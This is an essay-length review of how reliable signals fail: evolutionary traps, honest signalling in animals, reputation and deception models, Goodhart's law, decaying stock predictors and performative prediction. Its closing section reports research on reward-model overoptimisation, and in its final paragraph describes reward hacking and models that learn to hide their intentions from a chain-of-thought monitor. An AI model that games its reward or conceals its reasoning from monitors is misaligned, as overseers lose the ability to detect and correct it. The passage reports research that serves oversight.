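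Mothers with good information placed their larvae where there was less competition, so weak larvae were more likely to survive. In beans without competitors, inbred larvae survived about 20% less often than outbred ones, but with six competitors they survived 84% less often. Selection against harmful variants is therefore weaker where cues are reliable. When Caddy and colleagues put their measurements into an existing model of evolution, the model predicted that harmful variants would accumulate over many generations in populations with reliable cues, and would do the most damage where those cues were absent.

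If the prediction is right, it gives another reason why formerly reliable cues could make stronger traps. Animals would make bad choices when the cue failed, and they would also have become less able to survive those choices. However, the experiment didn't follow the beetles over generations, and Caddy and colleagues think they probably overestimated the disadvantage of learning in unpredictable conditions.

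### Habits, and traps that animals learn

An animal that has learned something useful must also decide how long to go on learning. *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits* (Leimar, Dall and colleagues, 2026) models a forager that chooses among eight kinds of food whose value it doesn't know. While it compares them, it pays less attention to predators. If it forms a habit, it keeps choosing the same food, stops updating its estimates and watches for predators instead.

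The forager lives for up to 1,000 trials, and after 500 the value of every food changes. For each food, a number h measures how consistently the forager has been choosing it, starting near zero. Each time the forager chooses a food, that food's h moves a fixed fraction α of the way to 1, and the h of every other food falls by the same fraction of its value. A habit begins when h passes a threshold. Both α and the threshold evolve, and in the main simulation they settled at 0.13 and 0.52 on average. At those values, about six choices of the same food in a row would form a habit.

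A forager that never stopped exploring had a 62% chance of surviving all 1,000 trials, and one that acted purely from habit had an 85% chance. Foragers with the evolved strategy explored briefly after each change and then formed a habit. They had an 84% chance of surviving and still ended up with nearly the best food. Habits took about three times as long to form when the rewards from each food varied widely as when they were steady. Habits did not evolve when conditions changed often and exploring added little or no risk from predators.

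Once the forager forms a habit, it stops using fresh outcomes to check its choice. In the main version of the model, this is safe because a second cue, such as a change of season, indicates with near certainty when to start learning again. The forager now depends on that cue instead of checking whether the food is still good, and the model assumes that the cue is still reliable. Leimar and colleagues also tried a version in which a run of poor rewards breaks the habit. This worked too, but less well when rewards were noisy, because bad luck then looks much like a real change.

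Animals often lack the feedback that would break a habit or correct an inherited response. Some mistakes are fatal, and others involve a choice the animal makes only once. If a pond dries out and the tadpoles die, the frog that laid the eggs has usually left already, so it can't learn from their deaths. A mayfly may learn the right lesson only after it has laid its eggs, when it is too late to use it.

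The mistake of avoiding something good is particularly hard to unlearn, because an animal that stays away gets no new evidence. An animal that wrongly eats a mildly harmful food, by contrast, keeps getting evidence of its mistake. Suppose a food is good 80% of the time and each animal gives it up permanently after one bad meal. After ten opportunities to eat it, only 11% of the animals will still be doing so. To correct this kind of mistake, an animal must occasionally try things it has learned to avoid.

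Learning can also create a trap where none existed. Greggor and colleagues describe gannets that follow fishing boats to eat discarded fish. These meals are a good choice at first because they take little effort, so the gannets learn to look for boats. But the discards are poorer food than the fish they would otherwise catch, and are unsuitable for their chicks. Boats still predict an easy meal as reliably as ever, and the harm to the chicks comes later, at the nest, so the gannet's own experience gives it no reason to stop following them.

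## Signals whose senders can deceive

The sender of a signal often gains from a receiver's mistake, whereas nobody gains when a mayfly takes a road for a stream. A weak animal benefits if its rivals think it is strong, and a dishonest adviser may profit when clients follow bad advice. A sent signal can therefore become unreliable just because senders have started to benefit from lying. To judge whether a good record still applies, a receiver needs to know what kept the senders honest and whether it still does.

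### What keeps senders honest

Biologists call a signal honest if it gives receivers reliable information, whether or not the sender intends it to. Some signals are honest because sender and receiver want the same thing. When a jay calls at a predator that is stalking it, the predator learns that the jay has seen it and usually gives up. Both save time, because the hunt would probably have failed.

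When senders and receivers have conflicting interests, a signal stays reliable only if something prevents senders from lying or keeps them from benefiting by it. A physical link between the signal and the trait it indicates can do this. Large toads croak at a lower pitch than small ones because of their anatomy, so a small toad can't easily sound like a large one. Sending the signal may also be more difficult or harmful for liars than for honest senders, or others may punish those who lie.

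*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) describes a model of punishment that Magnus Enquist published in 1985. Weak and strong animals compete for food, and any of them can signal that it is strong without effort. A weak animal that bluffs scares off other weak animals but has to fight the strong ones. If a bluff gains 1 against a weak opponent and loses 5 against a strong one, a weak animal benefits from bluffing on average only when fewer than one opponent in six is strong. If a disease kills most of the strong animals, weak animals can start to benefit from bluffing, and the signal can become unreliable even though it is the same signal and still takes no effort.

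### A signalling game with numbers

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) had people play a game that shows how costs can keep a signal honest. The sender is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and only the sender knows which. The sender chooses a strong or weak signal, and the receiver then decides whether to give the sender a resource worth 1,200 Hungarian forints. The receiver earns 1,200 forints by giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

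Let V be the value of the resource. Let k_H be the extra cost of the strong signal, compared with the weak one, for a high-quality sender, and k_L the extra cost for a low-quality sender. If receivers reward only strong signals, the strong signal pays for high-quality senders and not for low-quality ones when

k_H < V < k_L.

In one version of the game, k_H was 200 and k_L was 1,500. The last row of the table changes only k_L.

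| Sender | Extra cost of the strong signal | Net gain from sending it |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 200 | 1,000 |
| Low quality | 1,500 | −300 |
| Low quality, after lying becomes cheaper | 500 | 700 |

Suppose all players follow these incentives and a receiver has seen 10,000 strong signals, all from high-quality senders. If the 10,000 cases were independent and the process never changed, the receiver could be 95% confident that the signal was right at least 99.97% of the time. Now suppose k_L falls to 500. Low-quality senders start to use the strong signal, and soon only half of strong signals come from high-quality senders. Once receivers notice and stop rewarding the signal, neither type of sender has a reason to send it.

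The record contained no lies, and it would have looked the same if lying had cost 1,201 forints or 15,000, so it couldn't show how close the signal was to failing. Senders can also start lying when the costs stay the same. If the resource becomes worth 1,600 forints, a low-quality sender gains 100 by lying.

In the experiment, 196 students in Budapest played 20 rounds of each game, with neutral symbols as signals. The share of honest choices depended strongly on how much the extra cost differed between the two kinds of sender.

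| Extra cost of the strong signal | Honest choices by senders | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 for everyone | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

Even in the last row, signalling was far from fully honest. In the final rounds, about 65% of high-quality senders used the strong signal, compared with fewer than 10% of low-quality senders. At those rates, at least 87% of strong signals came from high-quality senders, but many high-quality senders went unrecognised.

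### The dispute over the handicap principle

The students' results bear on a long argument in biology about whether honest signals have to burden their senders. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is an honest signal because it is a handicap that only a good male can survive. He later argued that all reliable signals are reliable because they are wasteful. Most biologists rejected the idea until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he presented as proof.

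Penn and Számadó argue that biologists, including Grafen himself, misread Grafen's model. In their view, it supports a different idea that Zahavi proposed in 1977: males adjust their signals to their condition because a larger signal burdens a weak male more than a strong one. On this account, males signal as efficiently as they can, and their signals are honest despite that burden, not because of it. The economist Michael Spence had described nearly the same mechanism in the job market before Zahavi did.

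Only Zahavi's original idea predicts that a signal will become unreliable when honest senders can produce it for nothing. Számadó, Samu and Takács tested this by varying what high-quality senders paid for the strong signal. Choices were honest 60% of the time when these senders had to pay, 57% when the signal was free and 59% when they were paid to use it. The differences were not statistically significant. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, reach the same conclusion mathematically for a broad class of games, in which the cost to honest senders has no effect on whether honesty is stable and can be zero or negative.

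Grafen later accepted much of this. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, agree that honest signals can do the sender little harm as long as faking them would do a lot. In their model, the tail length that is best for flying increases with a male's quality. Females use tail length to judge quality, so males benefit from growing longer tails than they need. If the best length for flying rises steeply with quality, a poor male would fly very badly with a good male's tail, so good males hardly need to exaggerate. If it rises gently, the longer tail would hamper a poor male less, so good males grow much longer tails to stand out. When the slope falls to half, the exaggeration in high-quality males roughly doubles.

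Biernaskie and colleagues still call the most extravagant signals in this range handicaps, and they explain the whole range with one theory. Penn and Számadó want biologists to drop the term "handicap". But both sides agree that honesty depends on how much a sender would lose by lying, and the evidence is against Zahavi's stronger claim that reliable signals have to be wasteful.

Biologists learn little about whether a signal will stay reliable by measuring how much it harms honest animals. They need to know how much lying would harm an animal, which is harder to measure because honest animals don't lie. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (2025) describes this difficulty in young birds, which beg their parents for food. More intense begging did not harm the chicks' health, but harm might appear only at deceptive levels of begging. Researchers can't easily observe those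 levels, because chicks that have eaten enough don't beg voluntarily.

### Sticklebacks in murky water

Male three-spined sticklebacks court females with a zigzag dance and red colouring. Rivals attack males that court, which makes courting riskier for weak males than for strong ones. Algae can remove this deterrent to weak males by making the water cloudy.

In an experiment published in 2007, Bob Wong, Ulrika Candolin and Kai Lindström observed male sticklebacks in clear water and in water clouded by algae, with and without a rival male. In clear water, males in poor condition courted less when they had a rival, so the amount of courtship showed which males were in good condition. In cloudy water, males in poor condition did not cut back, so courtship was a worse guide to condition. Even a female who watched from close up could have been misled, because the males had changed their behaviour.

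Candolin, Tukiainen and Bertell (2016), in *Environmental change disrupts communication and sexual selection in a stickleback population*, found that algal blooms made male sticklebacks' visual signals a less reliable guide to whether their offspring would survive.

These results don't carry over to every population or species. *Relationships between male secondary sexual traits, physiological state and offspring viability* (2022) studied sticklebacks from a river in north-western Spain. The males' sexual signals were already a poor indicator of their physical state, possibly because these fish live short lives and invest everything in one breeding season. A male's aggressiveness did predict the viability of his offspring. Sundin, Aronsen and colleagues (2017), in *Sex in murky waters*, found that cloudy water had the opposite effect on mating in pipefish, increasing sexual selection on males.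 A biologist has to know what kept a signal honest in clear water to predict how murky water will affect it.

### Fiddler crabs with regrown claws

A male fiddler crab has one huge claw, which he waves at females and uses to threaten and fight other males. According to *Evolutionary variation in the mechanics of fiddler crab claws*, a claw built only for display would save energy, but its owner couldn't defend his territory. A big claw therefore normally belongs to a strong fighter.

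Crabs that lose the claw can grow a new one, which in some species reaches full length but is lighter and weaker. In a 2009 study of one such species, Simon Lailvaux, Leeann Reaney and Patricia Backwell measured how hard each male could close his claw and how well he resisted being pulled out of a burrow. Claw size indicated both abilities in males with original claws, but neither in males with regrown claws.

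Backwell and other colleagues reported in 2000 that up to 44% of males in populations of a related species had regrown claws. A rival could fight a male to find out whether his large claw is weak, but that is dangerous when more than half of large claws are as strong as they look. Bluffing can therefore persist even when it is common.

A crab becomes a bluffer only after losing a claw, whereas a low-quality sender in the signalling game chooses to bluff. The reliability of the crab's signal therefore depends partly on how often crabs are injured. A rival with long experience of one beach could be wrong about another where more males have lost claws. *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* (2024) simulates dishonest signals, which raise only an animal's apparent strength, and honest signals, which also serve as weapons. Both kinds grew to exaggerated sizes, but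 the honest ones grew larger because they also helped in fights.

### Mimicry

Wasps, coral snakes and many other dangerous animals have bright patterns that predators tend to avoid, either from experience or by instinct. Harmless species sometimes evolve the same pattern, which biologists call Batesian mimicry. The more mimics there are for each dangerous animal, the less reliable the pattern is.

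Suppose there are D dangerous animals and M mimics with the same pattern, and that a predator meets them in proportion to their numbers. The chance that the pattern indicates danger is D/(D + M). If a predator gains b by eating a mimic and loses c by attacking a dangerous animal, it should attack when

M × b > D × c.

The table assumes that b is 1 and c is 5.

| Dangerous animals | Mimics | Pattern means danger | Average result of an attack |
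|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 91% | −4.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | −2.0 |
| 100 | 400 | 20% | −0.2 |
| 100 | 600 | 14% | +0.1 |
| 15 | 100 | 13% | +0.2 |

A predator should still obey the warning when it is wrong four times out of five, because ignoring a true warning is so harmful. The last row shows that a decline in the dangerous species can make the warning fail even if the number of mimics does not increase.

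David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig measured this effect with snakes in 2001. Harmless kingsnakes in the south-eastern United States and Arizona have coloured rings like those of venomous coral snakes, and some live where there are no coral snakes. The researchers put out about 1,200 plasticine snakes, some ringed, some striped and some plain brown, and later counted those with bite marks. Predators attacked the ringed models less than the others only where coral snakes lived. In a later study of areas without coral snakes, the group found that predators attacked ringed models most where the harmless ringed snakes were common.

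Predators can also keep heeding a warning after it stops indicating danger. Coral snakes disappeared from the Sandhills of North Carolina around 1960. Christopher Akcali and David Pfennig compared kingsnakes, which are harmless mimics of coral snakes, collected there over the following decades. They reported in 2014 that the kingsnakes had come to resemble coral snakes more closely. They think that too few generations of predators have passed for avoidance to fade, and that it fades slowly because it long prevented fatal mistakes. The rings no longer indicate danger there, but a predator that avoids every ringed snake can't learn this.

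*The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (2025) models plants that respond to each other's warnings of attack, which travel through fungi connecting their roots. A plant can gain by sending a false warning because its competitors waste resources on defence. But false warnings favour plants that ignore warnings, so in the model false warnings last only for a while. More generally, dishonest signals can persist if they are rare enough that receivers still benefit from responding.

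### Sensory traps

Some signals work because they resemble something the receiver already responds to. Biologists call this a sensory trap. Unlike the evolutionary traps that catch mayflies, a sensory trap has a sender that produces the misleading signal and benefits from the response.

Female *Neumania papillator* water mites wait for small swimming prey and grab at the vibrations it makes. A courting male approaches and trembles his legs at a similar frequency. The female often turns and clutches him as if he were prey, which shows him where she is. He then deposits packets of sperm near her. The biologist Heather Proctor found that hungry females responded more than well-fed ones, as one would expect if they were trying to catch food.

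The female's response evolved because vibrations had been a reliable sign of food, and males benefit from that record without contributing to it. Their trembling makes vibrations a less specific sign of food. Females may still do best by grabbing at every vibration, since a female that waited for more evidence would miss prey. Responding to the males' signal may even help females. Female fiddler crabs approach the small sand hoods that males of some species build, apparently because the hoods look like places to hide from predators. This helps the females find mates more easily and with less risk on the way.

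If mistaking a male's signal for the thing it resembles harms females, those that can tell the two apart have an advantage. In some Mexican fish of the family Goodeidae, males have a yellow band on the tail that resembles an insect larva, and females of some species bite at it. Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez reported in 2005 that females of species with more conspicuous bands are less inclined to treat the band as food, but still find it attractive in a mate. Female sea lampreys follow the smell of larvae to find good places to breed, and males release one of the compounds in that smell. The females use a second compound to distinguish males from larvae, so they can respond to both.

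### A source that may be a friend or an enemy

A human sender can adapt faster than a fish, and can tell the truth now to profit from a lie later. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analyses a receiver who repeatedly relies on a source with uncertain motives. The source may be a friend, who shares the receiver's interests, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed. After each report, the receiver finds out whether it was true. Some reports matter much more than others, and an enemy may tell the truth about small matters to gain influence over a large one.

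A simplified version shows when an enemy should cash in this reputation. Suppose the receiver believes every report until the first lie, and nothing after it. An enemy gains s by lying when the stakes are s, and gains nothing by telling the truth. Let V be what an enemy can expect to gain from being trusted at the start of a period, before the stakes are known. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the enemy gives to the next period compared with this one, which is lower if the relationship may end. The enemy should lie when

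s > δV.

For example, let the stakes be 1 in 98% of periods and 100 in the other 2%, with δ = 0.99. An enemy who waits for high stakes has

V = 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.99 × V,

which gives V ≈ 67, so δV is about 66. The enemy therefore tells the truth whenever the stakes are 1 and lies the first time they are 100. On average, 49 truthful reports come before the lie. Only an enemy with a δ below about 0.34 would lie over small stakes. In Sobel's full model, the receiver also takes the possibility of an enemy into account when deciding how far to trust a report.

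How much a truthful record says about the source depends on what an enemy would have done. Suppose the receiver starts with a 10% probability that the source is an enemy, and friends always tell the truth. If an enemy tells the truth at low stakes with probability q, then after n truthful reports at low stakes

P(enemy) = 0.1 × qⁿ / (0.1 × qⁿ + 0.9).

| How often an enemy tells the truth at low stakes | P(enemy) after 10 truthful reports | After 1,000 |
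|---|---|---|
| Always | 10% | 10% |
| 99.9% of the time | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| 99% of the time | 9.1% | 0.0005% |
| Half the time | 0.01% | practically 0% |

If enemies lie half the time, ten truthful reports almost rule out that the source is an enemy. But if enemies always tell the truth when the stakes are low, 1,000 true low-stakes reports provide no evidence of whether the source is a friend or an enemy, because both would send the same reports. If the same enemies always lie when the stakes are high, the next high-stakes report has a 90% chance of being true, the same as before the first report. A receiver who treated all reports as exchangeable would conclude from those 1,000 true reports, with 95% confidence, that the source is right at least 99.7% of the time.

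A receiver may not know how enemies behave. Suppose 10% of senders are enemies and the rest always tell the truth. Half of the enemies lie half the time, and the other half lie only when the stakes are high. After 1,000 truthful low-stakes reports, the sender is almost certainly not the first kind of enemy, and the probability that it is an enemy at all is about 5.3%. More of these reports would not lower that probability further, because the second kind of enemy also tells the truth when the stakes are low.

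A true report at high stakes is much more informative than one at low stakes. If every enemy would lie when the stakes reach 100, one true report at those stakes shows that the source is a friend. But if some enemies would wait for stakes of 10,000, the same report doesn't rule them out. A receiver should therefore check whether the record includes occasions when a lie would have been as profitable as it would be now.

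### When reputation keeps a sender honest

Reputation can also give a selfish source a lasting reason to tell the truth, as when an adviser earns a fee for every true report. Sobel's theory covers this case too, and explains how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. The enemy in the simplified example had no such reason, because true reports brought it only the chance to lie later.

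Suppose the fee is v per period, and a lie brings an extra gain g. Each lie comes to light with probability d, and clients then never hire the adviser again. If δ is again the weight of the next period, the adviser does better by staying honest when

g ≤ d × δv / (1 − δ).

With v = 1, δ = 0.95 and certain discovery, the right-hand side is 19, so the adviser resists any lie worth less than 19 fees. If only half of all lies are discovered, the limit falls to 9.5 fees. If discovery is certain but the adviser expects to retire soon and δ falls to 0.5, the limit is 1 fee. The adviser's past reports could be equally good in all these cases.

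The news of a lie also has to reach future clients. *Giving Gossips Their Due* (Gazzale, 2009) studies sales in which only the individual buyer observes the seller's quality. Reputation still encourages good quality if buyers share what they learned, but sharing takes effort and mainly helps strangers. Clients therefore need a reason to report their experiences.

A further problem arises when the adviser and its clients know when their relationship will end. In the last round, the adviser has no reputation to protect and lies if it would benefit. Clients expect this and ignore the last report, so the adviser has no reputation to protect in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a similar game in which a firm tries to deter competitors by seeming tough. They found that a small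 doubt about the firm's motives makes it worthwhile for the firm to build a reputation in the early rounds. This incentive weakens as the end approaches, so good behaviour in early rounds is a poor guide to behaviour in the last few.

Reputation may also keep a source believable without making it fully honest. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) models a patient sender who advises a series of receivers, each of whom can see all earlier reports and outcomes. The sender always wants the receiver to act, for example by buying something, and gains 1 each time the receiver does. Lying causes the sender psychological discomfort, which lowers the sender's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1 that only the sender knows.

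Suppose a purchase is good 30% of the time, and gains the receiver 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad. In a single meeting, every sender would say "buy" regardless, so the receiver would ignore the advice and not buy. With a reputation to protect, a sender who always told the truth and was believed would earn 0.3 per period. But if receivers think the lying cost could be as high as 0.8, a very patient sender with a cost of 0.2 can earn up to

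0.3 × [1 + (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4)] ≈ 0.50.

As the highest lying cost that receivers consider possible approaches 1, the most the sender can earn approaches what it would earn by recommending every good purchase and three-sevenths of the bad ones. The sender can earn this much only by lying some of the time. Recommendations made at those rates are right only half the time, which is just enough for receivers to follow them.

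In Sobel's story, a friend never lies, so a lie exposes the sender as an enemy. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, even the sender with the highest lying cost sometimes lies, so a lie damages a reputation without destroying it. A sender can therefore exploit the receivers' trust, rebuild it with truthful reports and then exploit it again.

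## How relying on a signal can change it

An adviser who exploits a client's trust intends to deceive, but honest use can also make a signal unreliable. Suppose that a side road into a town has been faster than the main road on 95% of mornings, usually taking 10 minutes instead of 20. Then:

1. A navigation company notices the pattern and recommends the side road.
2. Several hundred drivers follow the recommendation.
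3. The side road fills up and the main road empties, until both take about 16 minutes.
4. The side road is now faster on only about half of mornings.

The record was accurate, but it described mornings when few drivers knew about the side road, and the recommendation told many more drivers about it.

Feedback can also arise when people reward a good score, because others will then look for ways to raise it. Similarly, people who act on a warning may prevent what it predicted.

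### Goodhart and Campbell

In the early 1970s, British economists had equations that seemed to predict how much money people would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The Bank of England hoped to use them to choose the interest rate that would produce the growth in the money supply it wanted. After 1971, the money supply grew much faster than the equations predicted. In a 1975 paper discussing the failure, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control.

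The British case is less clear-cut than Goodhart's law suggests, because in 1971 the authorities also lifted limits on bank lending, and banks began to compete harder for deposits. Those changes would have disturbed the equations even if nobody had used them to set policy. The best-known wording of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. Goodhart's subject was closer to the Lucas critique, since nobody was giving banks or savers a score to improve.

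In a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials use a numerical indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity they want to monitor. One of his examples was an experiment in Texarkana, in which contractors taught pupils who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much the pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test. Campbell also described a crackdown on crime under President Nixon that mainly led police to record fewer crimes and class others as less serious.

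Campbell thought test scores could be a good sign of achievement as long as teachers aimed at general competence. Suppose pupils' skills have a variance of 1 and the test adds random errors with a variance of 0.25. The correlation between score and skill is then 0.89. If teachers start coaching for the test, and coaching raises scores by amounts that are unrelated to skill and have a variance of 1, the correlation falls to 0.67. If coaching raised every score equally, the correlation would stay at 0.89 and the scores would rank pupils as well as before, but they would overstate pupils' skill. Coaching may also take time away from teaching, the distortion Campbell warned about.

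Neither Goodhart nor Campbell estimated how often or how quickly indicators fail this way. As with honest signals in animals, much depends on whether faking a good score is easier than earning one.

### Predictors of share returns

Investors who act on a signal that predicts share returns change the prices that made it useful. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth 110 in a year, a return of 10%. If a published study leads investors to buy it until the price reaches 105, the return falls to 4.8%. Returns may also fall after publication because luck had made the signal look good. Only the first explanation implies that the signal used to work.

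A stock predictor's returns can fall after a study because luck in the original data exaggerated them, or because investors started trading on the predictor. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated these causes by using the delay between the end of a study's data and its publication. Luck in the original data stops inflating the returns as soon as those data end, but most investors learn about the predictor only later. The fall in returns before publication therefore mainly reflects statistical exaggeration, and any further fall afterwards can reflect investors' use of the predictor.

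They examined 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
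| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls differ slightly from the falls in the simple averages (31% and 55%) because they come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns. McLean and Pontiff could reject two extreme explanations. If the predictors had been entirely the result of luck, returns would have dropped to zero as soon as the original samples ended. If the predictors had been entirely real and investors had then removed the whole opportunity, returns would have stayed the same until publication and disappeared afterwards.

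They treat the 26% fall in returns as an upper limit on statistical exaggeration, because some investors read working papers and start trading before publication. That leaves at least 32 percentage points of the total fall for the effect of publication. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, and so did bets against the shares with poor predicted returns. Returns fell further where the shares were cheap to trade. The fall was also larger for predictors with higher original returns, but this is weaker evidence of publication's effect, because luck would produce the same pattern.

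*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) uses timing to argue that luck explains only a small part of the fall in returns. If luck explained the fall, returns should drop within months of the end of the sample. The paper instead finds a gradual fall, of about 25% after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten. It attributes about half of the three-year fall, or about 12 points, to publication bias, and the other 38 points of the ten-year fall to a real decline in expected returns.

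But publication isn't necessarily the cause of a real decline. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) calculated about 29,000 ratios from companies' accounts without any theory about which ones should matter. They matched 200 published predictors with ratios that also had statistically significant returns in the same sample periods. After those periods, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns on average, and the ratios kept 51%.

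Journals had never published most of these ratios, so publication probably doesn't explain all of their decline. Cheaper trading and faster computers could have reduced both sets of returns. But publication may also have contributed, because the strongest ratios concerned the same themes as published research, such as investment and share issues. Investors who traded on the published versions would therefore have moved the prices of many of the same shares.

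The average returns of the strongest themes from 1963–80 did not fall from 1981 to 2004. After 2004, they were only 40% as large as in 1963–80. Luck in the original sample is a poor explanation for a decline that began 24 years after that sample ended.

Chen and colleagues found that predictors whose original papers explained them by risk did no better afterwards than the ratios, and possibly worse. Economists had hoped that a good explanation would show which predictors would last. For example, if high returns compensate investors for risk, investors who learn about them have no reason to buy more of the risky shares, so the returns should persist. Chen and colleagues infer that either the risk explanations were wrong and the shares were mispriced, or the rewards for those risks weakened over time.

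*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) also found that returns relative to risk for a set of 72 predictors fell by about half after publication. The date of publication was the best guide to the size of the fall, which was larger for more recent predictors. Either explanation could account for this, because later researchers had more data to search for lucky patterns and later investors could act on a published pattern more quickly.

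### When predictions change outcomes

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes what it is about. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term to the field in 2020. The formal definition replaces the single present distribution p₁(x, y) with a distribution D(h), which depends on the decision rule h that people use. As Kim and Perdomo (2023) explain in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, the expected loss of a rule is then

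L(h) = the average of ℓ(x, h(x), y) over cases (x, y) drawn from D(h),

where ℓ is the loss for one case. If people used a different rule h₀ while they collected the record, then the record comes from D(h₀). A test on that record measures how well h would have predicted outcomes under h₀, which may differ from how well it predicts once people use it.

Kim and Perdomo give the example of American schools that use predictions to find pupils at risk of not graduating. Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils and a model flags 200 of them. At first, the school does nothing with the predictions. It then tutors every flagged pupil, which reduces their chance of dropping out from 80% to 20%.

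| | Before tutoring | With tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged pupils who drop out | 160 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Other pupils who drop out | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 80% |

The predictions now look much worse, although they have helped 120 pupils stay in school. The model is still as good at finding pupils who would probably drop out without tutoring. An evaluator who looked only at the last column might recommend scrapping the model.

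Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, describe this as concept shift without covariate shift. The pupils are the same, but the chance of each outcome given their characteristics has changed. If π is the share of flagged pupils who receive tutoring, then

P(drop out | flagged) = (1 − π) × 80% + π × 20%.

The figure falls from 80% to 20% as π rises from 0 to 1, so the model looks less accurate the more the school relies on it.

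Reliance can also make a useless signal look informative. In one of Mishler and Dalmasso's simulations, a model predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners, using a variable unrelated to income, loans or houses. Lenders nevertheless approve more loans for applicants in one group when the prediction is positive. Under the simulation's assumptions, 75% of that group would become homeowners whatever the model predicted. If lenders approved every applicant in the group who had a positive prediction, 91% of those applicants would become homeowners, compared with 75% of the rest. The model's record would then make it look informative, but only because lenders had relied on it.

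### What a stable point guarantees

A natural response to performative predictions is to keep retraining on the latest outcomes. Retraining may settle at a stable point, which is a rule h* whose average loss on the data it produces, D(h*), is no higher than any other rule's on the same data.

Suppose the school's model forecasts that flagged pupils will drop out with probability p, and the school tutors a share p of them. The share who drop out is then 0.8 − 0.6p. If the first forecast is 80%, successive rounds of retraining change it to 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, and it gradually approaches 50%. When the forecast is 50%, the school tutors half of the flagged pupils and half drop out, as predicted.

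Retraining doesn't always settle on one forecast. If the school instead tutors a share 2p, up to a maximum of everyone, the same process ends up alternating between forecasts of 20% and 56%. After a forecast of 56%, the school tutors everyone, so only 20% drop out. The next forecast is 20%, so the school tutors only 40% of students, and 56% drop out. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the loss function has a suitable shape and the distribution responds weakly enough to a change in the rule.

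A stable point removes one reason to distrust the record, because outcomes collected there come from the same distribution as those that will follow, as long as people keep responding to the rule in the same way and nothing else changes. But if the school runs out of money for tutors, the drop-out rate among flagged pupils will return to 80%.

Stability also doesn't mean that the outcome is good. At the stable point, 100 flagged pupils drop out, but tutoring all the flagged pupils would reduce this to 40. Kim and Perdomo distinguish between forecasting, where the aim is to be right, and steering, where the aim is a better outcome. For either aim, the school needs to know how many pupils would drop out with tutoring and how many without it. It could find out by choosing at random which pupils to tutor. Kim and Perdomo prove that, given such data and a suitable learning algorithm, one predictor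 can support nearly optimal decisions for many aims. Their result covers cases where a prediction affects a person's outcome, but not cases where people change their characteristics to get a more favourable prediction.

### Rewarding a measure in AI training

People who train AI models deliberately apply the kind of pressure that Goodhart and Campbell described. Because they can't ask humans to judge every answer a chatbot gives during training, they collect some human comparisons between answers and train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model may predict people's preferences well for ordinary answers, but training favours answers with unusually high scores, and some of those scores are high because of the reward model's errors.

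In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, which they called overoptimisation. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a chatbot for a small model's score, that score kept rising. The score the large model gave the chatbot rose at first, then peaked and often fell.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised chatbot's answers and the original one's. For the simplest method, which generates n answers and picks the one with the best score, the gain in the large model's score was roughly

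d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gain is greatest when the chatbot picks from about 150 answers. It is about a third smaller when the chatbot picks from 60,000, although the chosen answer has an even higher score from the small model. Larger reward models, and more data to train them on, made the problem less severe.

In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues greatly reduced overoptimisation by combining several reward models. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that year that this helped but didn't solve the problem, because the reward models shared some of their errors. Averages of economic forecasts have the same weakness. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

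Reasoning models provide another signal that training can spoil. They write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can read it, or have another model read it, for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a reward without doing the task properly. In 2025, *CoT Monitoring* reported that a monitor caught far more reward hacking when it read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward, a little training made the model behave better. With more training, the model learned to hide its intentions while still taking shortcuts.

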